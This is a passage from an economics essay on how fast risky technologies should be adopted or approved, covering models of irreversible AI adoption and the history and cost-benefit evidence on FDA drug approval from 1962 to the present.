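Users can drop a bad product only if they can reverse their switch to it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology whose adoption may be irreversible. Every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

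A sector should switch to the technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds μ × λ × η × the lasting loss. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the kind that causes disasters, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance of being stuck with the technology afterward. Because μ falls over time, sectors should switch in order from safest to most dangerous.

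In their example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path. If it improves by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

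Faster progress calls for slower adoption when the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay forfeits only a small part of the long-run gains when they are growing quickly. When the damage is small compared with the gains, faster progress calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, and the decades in their example depend on guesses about risk that nobody can check yet.

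Their model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans thinks this is often wrong. His paper *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that the conclusion changes if people discover harms through use, because wide early adoption then reveals problems sooner. If society can withdraw the technology, even someone who expects it to do more harm than good may want to adopt it to find out whether it does.

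If society can't withdraw a product after release, how fast to release it depends on people's initial beliefs about whether it is good. Optimists should release it more slowly, and pessimists may have a reason to release it faster. Suppose a product has a 70 percent chance of being good, with the same monthly benefit and harm as before, and there are two periods of equal length. In Gans's model, with no discounting of the future, people learn nothing by waiting through the first period, and releasing the product to everyone in the second is worth 1. Releasing it to everyone at once is worth 2, but if the product is bad, everyone is stuck with it. Starting with about 60 percent of users is worth 3, because if the product is bad, people will probably discover this while the other 40 percent can still avoid it.

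The central disagreement is over whether laboratory tests or trials can reveal the harms that matter. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools, for example, may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. Gans replies that AI may make assessment harder and demotivate students but also create new, personalized ways to learn. A trial can measure the direct effect on the students in it, but it can't show how behavior will change once everyone has the technology. The same limit applies to benefits. A trial might show that an AI tutor raises the test scores of the pupils who have it, but provide little evidence of what would happen if every pupil in the country had one.

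Neither side recommends completing all testing before any release. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk looks low enough. Gans (2024), in the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can give a new model to people who defend computer systems before attackers get it. This limited release beats immediate public release across the range of costs examined. Learning first is not always best, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that stronger models can make safety research more productive, but waiting for them leaves the earlier period less protected.

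All of this work is about danger, so it supports tests of safety much more directly than tests of benefit. If a product merely fails to help, customers can usually correct the mistake by canceling their subscription.

### When the market does the job

People who use a useless product lose the money they paid, some time and the benefit of any better option they passed up. That is normally far less than the harm from a dangerous product. If the monthly harm in the third row of the table falls from 20 to 2, releasing the product without a test comes out ahead of testing it first, by 93.6 to 62.9, even though the product has a 40 percent chance of being useless. Testing would come out ahead only if about 70 percent or more of such products were useless. The case for making developers prove benefit is therefore weaker than the case for making them prove safety, as long as users can recognize a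 useless product and stop using it.

Companies that buy AI can run their own tests. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can pay for a small pilot before it sinks money into full deployment. The pilot's value lies in what the firm learns. In the model, the gain from AI depends on the firm's capabilities multiplied by the AI's quality, so the same system can pay off at one firm but disappoint at another. A regulator's trial elsewhere could miss that difference.

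Buyers are much worse at noticing that a product doesn't work when they can't see what would have happened without it. Patients taking corvadine, the hypothetical migraine drug, had 3.8 fewer migraine days a month, but the drug caused only 1.8 days of that reduction. Similarly, a child will know more in June than the previous September with or without an AI tutor. Parents can cancel the tutor at any time, but they have no good way to tell whether they should. A company's pilot without a comparison group has the same weakness.

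Markets also do little about harm to outsiders. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for social media platforms and disastrous for democracy. In their model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and the most harmful sectors may adopt it first. A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology by the expected damage its firms ignore, but it would need to know a great deal to set the tax.

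In a separate paper, Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm after it occurs works better than restrictions before release in many scenarios. *Certified Safe* questions whether lawsuits would work for frontier AI, because negligence would be hard to prove and the largest payouts would bankrupt the company being sued.

The market also works poorly when the buyer is not the person affected. If an employer's screening software rejects good applicants, the employer may never learn of the mistake, and the applicants can't cancel the contract.

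## Studies of drug lag and innovation since 1962

Since the early 1970s, economists have tried to estimate how many drugs strict approval rules keep companies from developing. They usually count new chemical entities (NCEs), drugs whose active compound nobody has marketed before. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) counted 233 NCEs introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971.

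Most studies of that drop measure the combined effect of several changes, so their estimates of what "the 1962 law" did don't isolate the effect of requiring proof of efficacy. That law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, also brought in controls on human trials and advertising and ended automatic approval. The FDA also got slower, taking about seven months to approve a new drug before 1962 and about 27 months from 1967 on.

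### Peltzman's forecast

Sam Peltzman, an economist of the Chicago school, published the best-known estimate of the law's effect on new drugs in 1973. He assumed that companies respond to demand, introducing more new drugs some time after Americans fill more prescriptions and spend more on doctors. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. The forecast was 41 new chemical entities a year, while the actual number was 16 (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

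*The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) summarizes Peltzman's estimate of what the 1962 law cost consumers. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors found out. He compared demand just after a drug's launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that Americans had wasted little money on useless drugs. He estimated that the law saved them about $100 million a year in such waste, but cost them $300 million to $400 million a year because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all consumer spending on drugs.

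Part of that loss came from the advertising rules. Peltzman found that demand for the typical new drug was lower after 1962, and he attributed this to the law's limits on what companies could claim. Thalidomide had also given doctors a reason to be wary of new drugs. A legislature could require proof of efficacy without copying those limits exactly.

His test for wasted money is also weaker than it looks. Unless doctors can tell when a drug isn't working, steady sales don't show that it is useful. Many migraine patients improve on a placebo, as in the corvadine example, so a worthless drug could keep selling for years. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, similarly objects that worthless patent medicines have often made a great deal of money.

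The forecast itself has a bigger problem. Peltzman's model contained only demand, so anything that made drugs harder to discover or develop after 1962 ended up in the shortfall. Grabowski and colleagues list several candidates:

- Companies may have used up the easy discoveries. The 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquilizers and drugs for high blood pressure, and the diseases that remained were the ones scientists understood least.
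- Thalidomide frightened companies and doctors. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have pursued fewer daring drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing."
- Toxicology had improved. Companies might have paid for the new and more expensive safety tests anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

The timing gives these explanations some support. Gieringer notes that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries also had slowdowns. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis sent the FDA a 73-page application for a drug in 1948, a 430-page application for one in 1958, and a 12,370-page application for one in 1962. President Kennedy signed the law in October 1962, so it can hardly explain most of that increase. By 1968, however, an application for an anesthetic had reached about 72,000 pages.

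The FDA had a different answer. It told the Senate in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years, so the country had lost only minor ones. Peltzman replied that the agency's list was highly subjective and that an unpublished version of it did show a decline. Sales data also count against the FDA here. From 1957–61 to 1967–71, new chemical entities fell from 20 percent of the market to 5.5 percent. If only the unimportant drugs had vanished, the new drugs' share of the market should have fallen much less than their number did, but the two fell about equally. (Whether the drugs that vanished worked is a separate question, since a drug can sell well without working.)

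### Baily's attempt to measure exhausted research

Martin Baily had published a model in 1972 that did include one of the rival explanations. He treated drug research like a factory that turns money into new drugs, and asked what had reduced its output per dollar. His equation, fitted to 1954–1969, was roughly

log(N/E) = constant − 1.337 D − 0.0385 P

where N is the number of drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, and E is their average research spending four to six years earlier, adjusted for inflation. D is 0 before 1962 and 1 afterward, so it stands for the law. P stands for depletion, meaning that earlier discoveries have left fewer to make. Baily measured it as the average number of new drugs a year over a seven-year window that began 13 years earlier and ended seven years earlier.

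Depletion and the 1962 law both seemed to matter. Research productivity was about 4 percent lower for each additional drug per year in the past average. With depletion held constant, the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8.

Grabowski and colleagues then ran the same equation on data to 1974. The coefficient on depletion shrank from 0.0385 to 0.003, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The depletion measure also did poorly in every other version of the equation they tried. The coefficient on the law rose to 2.26, which would mean that the law had made new drugs almost ten times as expensive.

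The way Baily measured depletion probably explains the failure. For 1969, his window covered 1956 to 1962, when companies introduced drugs at a record rate, so the measure was high. For 1974, it covered 1961 to 1967, which were mostly lean years, so the measure was low. Baily's equation therefore implied that research opportunities were recovering in the early 1970s. Actual productivity kept falling, which left the law as the equation's only explanation for the decline. The measure's failure doesn't show that depletion was unimportant, because a moving average of past introductions is a poor guide to how much scientists had left to find.

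### Britain as a comparison

A shortage of easy discoveries would have affected every country. Peltzman therefore compared the United States with Britain, and reported that American introductions fell 54 percent relative to British ones. But American companies sold many of their drugs in Britain, so a law that reduced American research would also reduce British introductions. Grabowski and colleagues dealt with this by counting only drugs discovered and introduced in the same country, and dividing that number by the industry's research spending there.

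Britain was a good comparison because it responded to thalidomide differently. In 1963 it set up a committee to review the safety of drugs before sale, something the United States had done since 1938. It did not require formal proof of efficacy, or official permission for human trials, until its Medicines Act came into force in 1971. British companies had access to the same science as American ones, and thalidomide had harmed British children, so the British should have been at least as cautious as the Americans.

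The table turns their productivity figures into research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. By the late 1960s, developing a new drug in the United States cost more than twice the roughly $12 million it would have cost if American costs had risen only as fast as British ones.

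Grabowski and colleagues refined this comparison with regressions. British productivity fell by about 15 percent a year from 1960 to 1970. They assumed that American productivity would have fallen just as fast without the 1962 law, and attributed any additional drop after 1961 to the law. On this basis, the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3. When they used the FDA's approval time as the measure of regulation, the multiple was just under 1.9. Allowing for the growing delay between research spending and drug sales lowered both estimates slightly. Their range was 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third of the total increase in costs on a proportional scale, so most of the increase had other causes.

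Some of the assumptions behind the estimate make it too low. British companies also wanted to sell in the United States, so American rules raised their costs too. Britain's safety committee may have slowed research there after 1963. The regressions attribute neither effect to regulation. A statistical test found no significant drop in British productivity in 1963, but it used only 11 years of data, and the estimated drop was about 30 percent.

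Other weaknesses could push the estimate either way. The British figures include only two years before the American law, too few to check whether productivity in the two countries had been moving together. An unusually productive 1960 or 1961 in either country would distort the estimate. The effects of anything else that changed in the United States around 1962 but not in Britain would be attributed to regulation. The method also counts every drug equally, so if the law kept a useless drug off the market, that counts as a loss of productivity.

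The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of the efficacy rule, because it covers everything that changed in American regulation after 1961, including the new controls on human trials. A simple before-and-after variable and the FDA's growing approval times both fitted the data well, so the regressions can't separate the effect of the law's requirements from that of slow officials.

The last row of the table comes a little closer to isolating the effect of an efficacy requirement. Britain began to require proof of efficacy in 1971, and its cost per drug then more than doubled while the American cost rose by about a third. Grabowski and colleagues suggest the new rules may be responsible. But Britain also made permission for human trials compulsory at the same time, and American companies were moving more of their research there, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to the efficacy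 requirement.

Their estimate covers only the cost of each drug. Higher costs also make research less profitable, so companies may do less of it. They cite an estimate that the pretax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced from 1966 to 1972. If that is right, the total effect on the number of new drugs could have been larger. According to Gieringer, Steven Wiggins later used data from the 1970s alone to estimate that regulation cut introductions by 60 percent.

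Large companies with operations abroad coped best. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that 51 firms introduced at least one new chemical entity in 1957–61, but only 23 did in 1967–71. Between those periods, the four largest firms' share of innovation, weighted by sales, rose from 24 to 49 percent, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent.

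### Drugs that arrived late

A drug may take years to reach patients after companies invent it. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, called the American delay the "drug lag." He and Louis Lasagna compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain. *Regulation and Drug Development* (Wardell and Lasagna, 1975) gives the results for 180 drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971.

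By the end of 1971, 82 of the drugs were on sale in both Britain and the United States. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in the same year. Another 98 drugs were on sale in only one country, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States. The gap was widest in drugs for the heart, lungs and stomach, and there was hardly any gap in cancer drugs.

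Wardell asked British specialists what they would do without the new drugs, since a longer list of drugs is not necessarily better. Asthma specialists thought only a third of their patients would be unaffected by losing two newer drugs that open the airways. One was salbutamol, now a standard asthma treatment. Only six of 45 relevant specialists in Rochester had heard of it.

Wardell and Lasagna also tried to count the deaths that resulted from the United States approving a safer type of sleeping pill five years after Britain did. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died in those years from accidental poisoning with sedatives and sleeping pills, and that earlier approval and promotion of the safer type would have prevented a third of those deaths. That is about 1,200 deaths, which people would have called a disaster if a new drug had caused them. The one-third is a rough guess based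 on how widely New Zealand's doctors had adopted the new pills, but the basic point that delaying a safer drug can cause deaths is sound.

These comparisons avoid one difficulty in the studies of innovation, because a shortage of new discoveries can't explain why an existing drug is on sale in London and not in New York. A company's home country might, since companies tend to launch at home first. But Grabowski and Vernon looked at drugs discovered in American laboratories and introduced in Britain. In 1960–62, only 6 of 57 such drugs reached Americans later than the British or not at all. In 1972–74, 18 of 28 did. Twelve of the 18 were not yet on sale in the United States when the study ended, and some may have arrived soon afterward, so the final figure somewhat exaggerates the change.

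By 1972 Britain also required proof of efficacy, yet drugs still reached it before the United States, so the lag must have depended a good deal on how each country applied its rule. British officials relied mainly on evidence that the companies submitted and left more to doctors' judgment, according to *Orphans in the Market*. They also put more effort into monitoring drugs after release.

### The beta blockers

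Beta blockers, which reduce the heart's workload, became the standard example of the drug lag, but popular accounts often get their history wrong. Econlib, for instance, dates their arrival to 1967 in Europe and 1976 in the United States, but American doctors had one beta blocker, propranolol, well before 1976. Until 1973, the FDA had approved it only for a few conditions, mainly disturbances of heart rhythm. That year the agency approved it for angina, the chest pain of heart disease, but as of 1975 it still had not approved it for high blood pressure. Doctors were allowed to prescribe propranolol off-label for both conditions, although that permission would not have protected them if a patient sued.

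The delay in approving these extra uses does involve efficacy, since a company has to prove that a drug works for each use it wants to advertise. But Wardell and Lasagna considered the proof for both uses unequivocal by then. If they were right, the efficacy rule itself would have allowed approval sooner.

The FDA suspected, based on results in one strain of mouse, that the newer beta blockers, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could tolerate better, might cause tumors. For a time it stopped large human trials of every beta blocker except propranolol. Scientists elsewhere did not fully accept the evidence, and British doctors went on prescribing the drugs. Because the concern was about safety, the FDA could have refused to approve the drugs under the 1938 Act, although the 1962 law let it control the trials.

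One official may have mattered as much as either law. Several FDA employees told Seidman that a single reviewer with the power to block heart drugs distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. Approvals resumed under the same statute after managers reorganized the work and moved some reviewers to other jobs. A later government investigation found that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline cautious staff, but that the drug industry had not directed them.

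The famous estimate of 10,000 American deaths a year goes back to Wardell, who wrote in 1978 that one beta blocker, practolol, could save that many lives after heart attacks. But practolol was already known in Britain to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. *Testing times*, a history of the case, calls it Britain's worst drug disaster of the 1970s and faults British regulators for being slow to warn doctors and to act against the drug. Other beta blockers were later shown to prevent deaths after heart attacks without this side effect, so approving the right one earlier could have saved many people. But the FDA's delay on practolol spared Americans a serious harm that nobody had predicted from the mouse tumors.

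### How the lag closed

Wardell told Congress in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly over the previous two and a half years. At the same hearing, Richard Crout, the head of the FDA's drug bureau, withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing of value. He said any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards for safety and effectiveness.

The lag lasted well beyond that hearing. From 1977 to 1987, Britain was first with 114 new drugs and the United States with 41, according to *The drug lag* (1989). The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of the decade from 1978 to 1987, so it wasn't shrinking. It ranged from less than a year for drugs against infections to more than five years for respiratory drugs. The FDA's demand for proof may explain some of that pattern, because it is usually much easier to show that an antibiotic works than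 that a heart or lung drug does.

Slow handling of applications explains another part of the lag. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1980 that the FDA took 34 months to approve an application when the law allowed six. *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* says the office traced most of the causes to operating practices at the agency and the companies, which could be fixed without a new law or rule.

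Review times have since fallen sharply, helped by the fees that companies began paying the FDA in the 1990s. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found, from 1,355 approvals, that the median fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. The lag with Europe eventually reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the United States was first to approve 64 percent of the new drugs approved in both places from 2001 to 2010. American companies still had to prove efficacy throughout this period, so a country can have an efficacy rule without lagging behind others that have similar rules. If every rich country requires the same trials, patients everywhere wait for them, and international comparisons will not detect that delay.

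### What a new drug costs now

The cost of developing a drug has risen enormously since these studies began. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.2 million per new chemical entity in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. Gieringer gives $24 million for 1976. *Longitudinal study of the impact of three major regulations* repeats a recent figure of $2.8 billion. None of these figures is adjusted for later inflation, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the increase.

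Figures near $2.8 billion for the cost of developing a new drug usually come from Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen, who in 2016 estimated $2.6 billion up to approval and about $2.9 billion including studies done afterward. Companies spent about $1.4 billion of the $2.6 billion, including what they spent on drugs that failed. The rest is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At the 10.5 percent annual return the three economists used, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

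Critics object that the estimate relies on confidential data from ten large companies, which outsiders can't check. In a 2020 paper, Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten used public financial filings instead and estimated a median cost of $985 million and an average of $1.3 billion for 63 new drugs. Their figures also include failures and the cost of capital. Public filings come disproportionately from small companies that develop few drugs, so their sample isn't typical either. The estimates range from about $1 billion to nearly $3 billion because the drugs and companies differ, as well as the methods.

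None of these figures isolates the cost of the efficacy rule, because companies would run some trials without it. They need to choose which drugs to pursue, and insurers and doctors want evidence. Even two pivotal trials for one successful drug are a fairly small part of the total cost, but trials of failed drugs and the time that trials take add a lot to the cost of testing. The doubling that Grabowski and colleagues found for the 1960s does not show that half of today's cost is due to regulation.

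### Long trials and the choice of research

Slow trials may also change which drugs companies try to develop. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A patent generally lasts 20 years from application, and companies usually apply before they begin human trials, so longer trials leave less time to sell the drug without competition.

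A company might have to choose between two drugs with equally good prospects. The first is for advanced cancer, and a trial can show within three years whether it extends patients' lives, because most have only months to live. The second is for early cancer, and its trial needs 12 years because most patients survive that long anyway. If each patent has 17 years left when the trial starts, the company would have 14 years of protected sales from the first drug and five from the second. It might choose the first even if the second would save more years of life.

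Companies do behave roughly this way. Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies run many more trials for cancers that kill quickly than for those that patients survive for a long time, and very few for drugs to prevent cancer. This skew is smaller in publicly funded trials. They also found relatively more research on blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted blood counts and other surrogate endpoints. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the distortion.

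This is closer to an effect of the efficacy rule than anything in the older studies, because it depends on how long a company must follow patients to prove that a drug works. But the rule isn't the only cause. Even if the law allowed companies to sell unproven drugs for early cancer, doctors might refuse to use them, and companies would then have to run the long trials anyway. Patent law is also partly responsible. If a company's exclusive rights began on the day of approval, a 12-year trial would still delay its income, but it wouldn't shorten the time the company could sell the drug without competition.

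## Estimates of what faster or slower approval costs and saves

Counts of missing and late drugs don't measure how much patients would have gained from them. Economists have tried to put a dollar value on the time approval takes, and their best test case is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies began paying the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had to complete 90 percent of priority reviews within six months and 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months, a limit later cut to ten. The law sped up the FDA's review of the evidence without changing what companies had to prove.

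### How economists build the estimate

Tomas Philipson, a University of Chicago economist who had advised the head of the FDA, led the main study. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, explain the method, which combines three kinds of data:

- Sales and prices give the value of a drug. Companies gain their revenue minus their costs. Patients gain the consumer surplus, which is what the drug is worth to them minus what they pay for it.
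- Review dates give the delay, and so how much sooner the law brought that value to patients and companies.
- Withdrawals give the harm. The economists counted deaths from drugs that the FDA approved under the law and that later came off the market for safety reasons.

The study used 663 drugs with projected lifetime sales of $1,149 billion. Approval times had been falling by about 2 percent a year before 1992, then fell by 9 or 10 percent a year under the first law and by about 5 percent a year after Congress renewed it in 1997. Using a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the economists estimated that the same sales would be worth about $15 billion, or 1.31 percent, more if they happened sooner. That is equivalent to moving every sale forward by about five months. Costs rose by about $4 billion, so companies gained roughly $11 billion overall.

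The patients' share involves more guesswork, because sales figures show what people paid, not the most they would have paid. It also grows when a patent expires and cheap copies go on sale. The economists therefore tried different assumptions about how much pricing power companies had. Their figures differ between the 2005 working paper by Philipson and colleagues and the final version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008).

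| | 2005 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to companies | $11–13 billion | $7–11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $5–19 billion | $7–20 billion |
| Combined gain | $18–31 billion | $14–31 billion |
| Equivalent in life-years | 180,000–310,000 | 140,000–310,000 |
| Life-years lost, at most | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |

The life-years gained are the dollar gains divided by $100,000, so $18 billion becomes 180,000 life-years and $31 billion becomes 310,000. Nobody counted patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun consider any value from $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year reasonable. At $300,000, the 2008 gain shrinks to between 47,000 and 103,000 life-years, which could be less than the 56,000 lost.

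Philipson and colleagues call the 56,000 an "extreme upper bound" because they blamed the law for every withdrawal since it began and assumed that nobody benefited from the withdrawn drugs. But they also left out nonfatal illnesses, which lowers the estimate. Philipson and Sun conclude that the FDA was probably too slow before 1992.

The companies' $11 billion averages about $17 million per drug across 663 drugs. But David Ridley of Duke University found that reaching the market four months early can add hundreds of millions of dollars in profit, according to Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026). Most of the value of speed probably comes from a few widely used drugs, and harm can be just as concentrated.

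### How Vioxx reverses the result

Philipson's team took its death counts from reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. For Vioxx, the arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the team arrived at 8,013 heart attacks requiring hospital treatment and 1,349 deaths. The FDA warns against using these reports to work out how often a drug causes harm. Researchers have found that 94 percent of harmful reactions to some types of drugs go unreported.

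In 2024 the political scientist Samuel DeCanio redid the calculation using an epidemiological study that compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took other anti-inflammatory painkillers. The study's results, applied to all American prescriptions, implied that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44 percent of them fatal. DeCanio kept the estimate by Philipson's team that each person who died lost 16.2 years of life.

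| | Voluntary reports | Epidemiology, low | Epidemiology, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Life-years lost (deaths × 16.2) | 21,854 | 627,264 | 997,920 |

Vioxx alone therefore took two to seven times as many life-years as the 2008 study credited the whole law with saving. DeCanio put the harm at $32 billion to $232 billion, depending on the number of deaths, the value of a life-year and the discount rate. Subtracting that from $31 billion, the highest estimate of the law's benefits, leaves a loss of $1 billion to $201 billion. The loss is as low as $1 billion only with the fewest deaths, the lowest value of a life-year and the highest discount rate. If the benefits were only $14 billion, the loss could reach $218 billion.

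Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, disputed the epidemiological estimate of Vioxx deaths, saying "These are not real deaths" and calling it a mathematical model built on assumptions. But DeCanio's result holds even with a much lower count. If 6 percent of Vioxx deaths had appeared in the voluntary reports, the true number would be about 22,500. Those deaths would amount to 364,000 life-years lost, still more than the law's largest estimated gain.

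It is harder to say how much of the harm the law caused. DeCanio attributes all of it to the law, as Philipson's team did, but acknowledges that the FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. With the low death count, the law's harms equal its benefits if there was a 22 to 49 percent chance that a slower FDA would have kept Vioxx off the market for good. The true chance may have been lower, since the law didn't relax the standard of proof.

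A slower FDA might still have approved Vioxx, but later. If approval had taken five more months and Merck had still withdrawn the drug in 2004, Americans would have avoided about a twelfth of the harm, or 52,000 to 83,000 lost life-years, assuming steady use. On that estimate, the law again does more good than harm. None of these calculations includes the pain that Vioxx relieved.

So the assessment of a law that affected hundreds of drugs depends on what would have happened to one of them. A single mistake with a popular drug can outweigh years of good decisions, even though only 2.5 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved from 1979 to 2002 later came off the market. A study of a few years without such a mistake would make fast approval look safer than it is. This matters for frontier AI because a single model can reach hundreds of millions of people within months.

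Officials may also be less cautious than critics of the FDA assume. In a brief on rushed drug reviews, the Cato Institute (2021) notes that everyone can see how many drugs an agency approves, while side effects may take years to appear. It still considers the overall effect of rushing unclear, because speed could help if regulators had been too conservative.

### Vaccines, generics and what people use while they wait

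A rare and very valuable product can also account for most of the cost of delay. The economist Casey Mulligan, who revisited Peltzman's work, estimated what a six-month delay of the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States. His simpler method gives $0.47 trillion, by multiplying 250,000 deaths in six months by the 90 percent that a vaccine would prevent and by $2.1 million per death. The value per death is low because the people who died were mostly old or ill, with an average of about four healthy years left, compared with 19 for the general population.

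Mulligan's other method adds the cost of avoiding infection. He puts the cost of a full shutdown of nonessential activity at $4.3 trillion per six months and scales it down. If a vaccine restored 3 to 10 percent of private production and cut deaths by a third to two-thirds, a six-month delay would cost $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. Most of that range comes from the effect on production, which he assumes rather than measures. He suggests this method gives higher figures than the simpler one because either one of his numbers is wrong or measures such as school closures went too far.

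Both methods estimate the cost of delaying a vaccine that works. Moderna made its first batch for human trials by February 7, 2020, but the 90 percent figure comes from later trials. One would also need to know the chance that an untested vaccine worked to judge whether releasing it would have been worth the risk, as in the release-or-test formula. Mulligan also assumes that delaying approval delays manufacturing and distribution by the same amount, although companies had distributed only about 14 million doses by the end of 2020.

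In 2020, the U.S. government saved a great deal of time on COVID-19 vaccines without giving up trials. Its $20 billion program, Operation Warp Speed, paid for mass production in advance and streamlined federal approval. In March, the drug industry's trade association had said a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months at best. Pfizer's vaccine received emergency authorization on December 11.

Mulligan also argues that people who can't get an approved product often turn to something worse that needs no approval. While waiting for vaccines during the pandemic, people canceled medical appointments and closed schools. One in five adults skipped or delayed care for a serious health problem. He cites a study in which schools that taught fully in person avoided about 10 of the 14 percentage points that other schools lost on math tests. Many school districts would not reopen until teachers had been vaccinated,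 so he attributes part of that loss to the wait for vaccines.

How much of it to attribute to the FDA is debatable, because school boards made those decisions and some could have reopened schools earlier. Mulligan replies that a regulator has to consider how people will respond. His other example is the FDA's 2010 replacement of the painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and abuse. Several studies concluded that many users switched to heroin and then illegal fentanyl, and that the additional deaths far outnumbered any that the change prevented. But the change was a restriction on an existing drug, and changes in law enforcement and technology also helped fentanyl spread.

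An estimate of what people lose when a regulator delays an AI model also has to specify what they would do instead. Some would use the previous model, which might be nearly as good. Others might use an untested foreign model or go without help.

Some approval delays produce almost no new knowledge. A generic copies a drug that the FDA has already approved and patients have taken for years, yet by 2015 the median generic took 42 months to get approved. In 2017 the FDA began giving priority to drugs with few or no generic competitors. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 without anyone having to accept weaker proof that a drug works, and Mulligan cites an estimate that the generics approved that year would save consumers $16 billion annually.

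### The $10 trillion year

Philipson published a much larger estimate in June 2026. *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report from the free-market group Unleash Prosperity, puts the value of cutting one year from the approval process at more than $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Cutting six years would create $49 trillion, according to the group's *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026). The figures cover drugs, biologics (products made from living organisms, such as vaccines) and medical devices.

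Philipson (2026), in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, estimates that consumers gain about $10.1 trillion from these products. Americans spent about $676 billion on them in 2024, and he says economic evidence puts the gain to consumers at around 15 times the price.

The multiple of 15 is far higher than the one implied by Philipson's own work on user fees. In that study, faster approval added $15 billion to the value of sales and at most about $20 billion to the welfare of consumers, a multiple of 1.3. At that multiple, a year would be worth about $0.9 trillion. The study inferred the value of drugs from what people paid for them. Patients with good insurance, or with no alternative, may value a drug at far more than they pay for it, so 1.3 could easily be too low. Still, the headline figure is imprecise, because it can change more than tenfold with this one assumption.

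The $10 trillion also represents a full year of benefits from everything now on sale, but a faster FDA can't speed up the arrival of products that patients already have. It works better as a rough guide to future products, whose benefits would arrive gradually as they replaced the current ones. If a twentieth of the market turned over each year, the gain would be about $500 billion a year for 20 years, which has a present value of $7.5 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. That is still enormous, but it assumes that new products will eventually replace everything on the market and be worth as much as what they replace.

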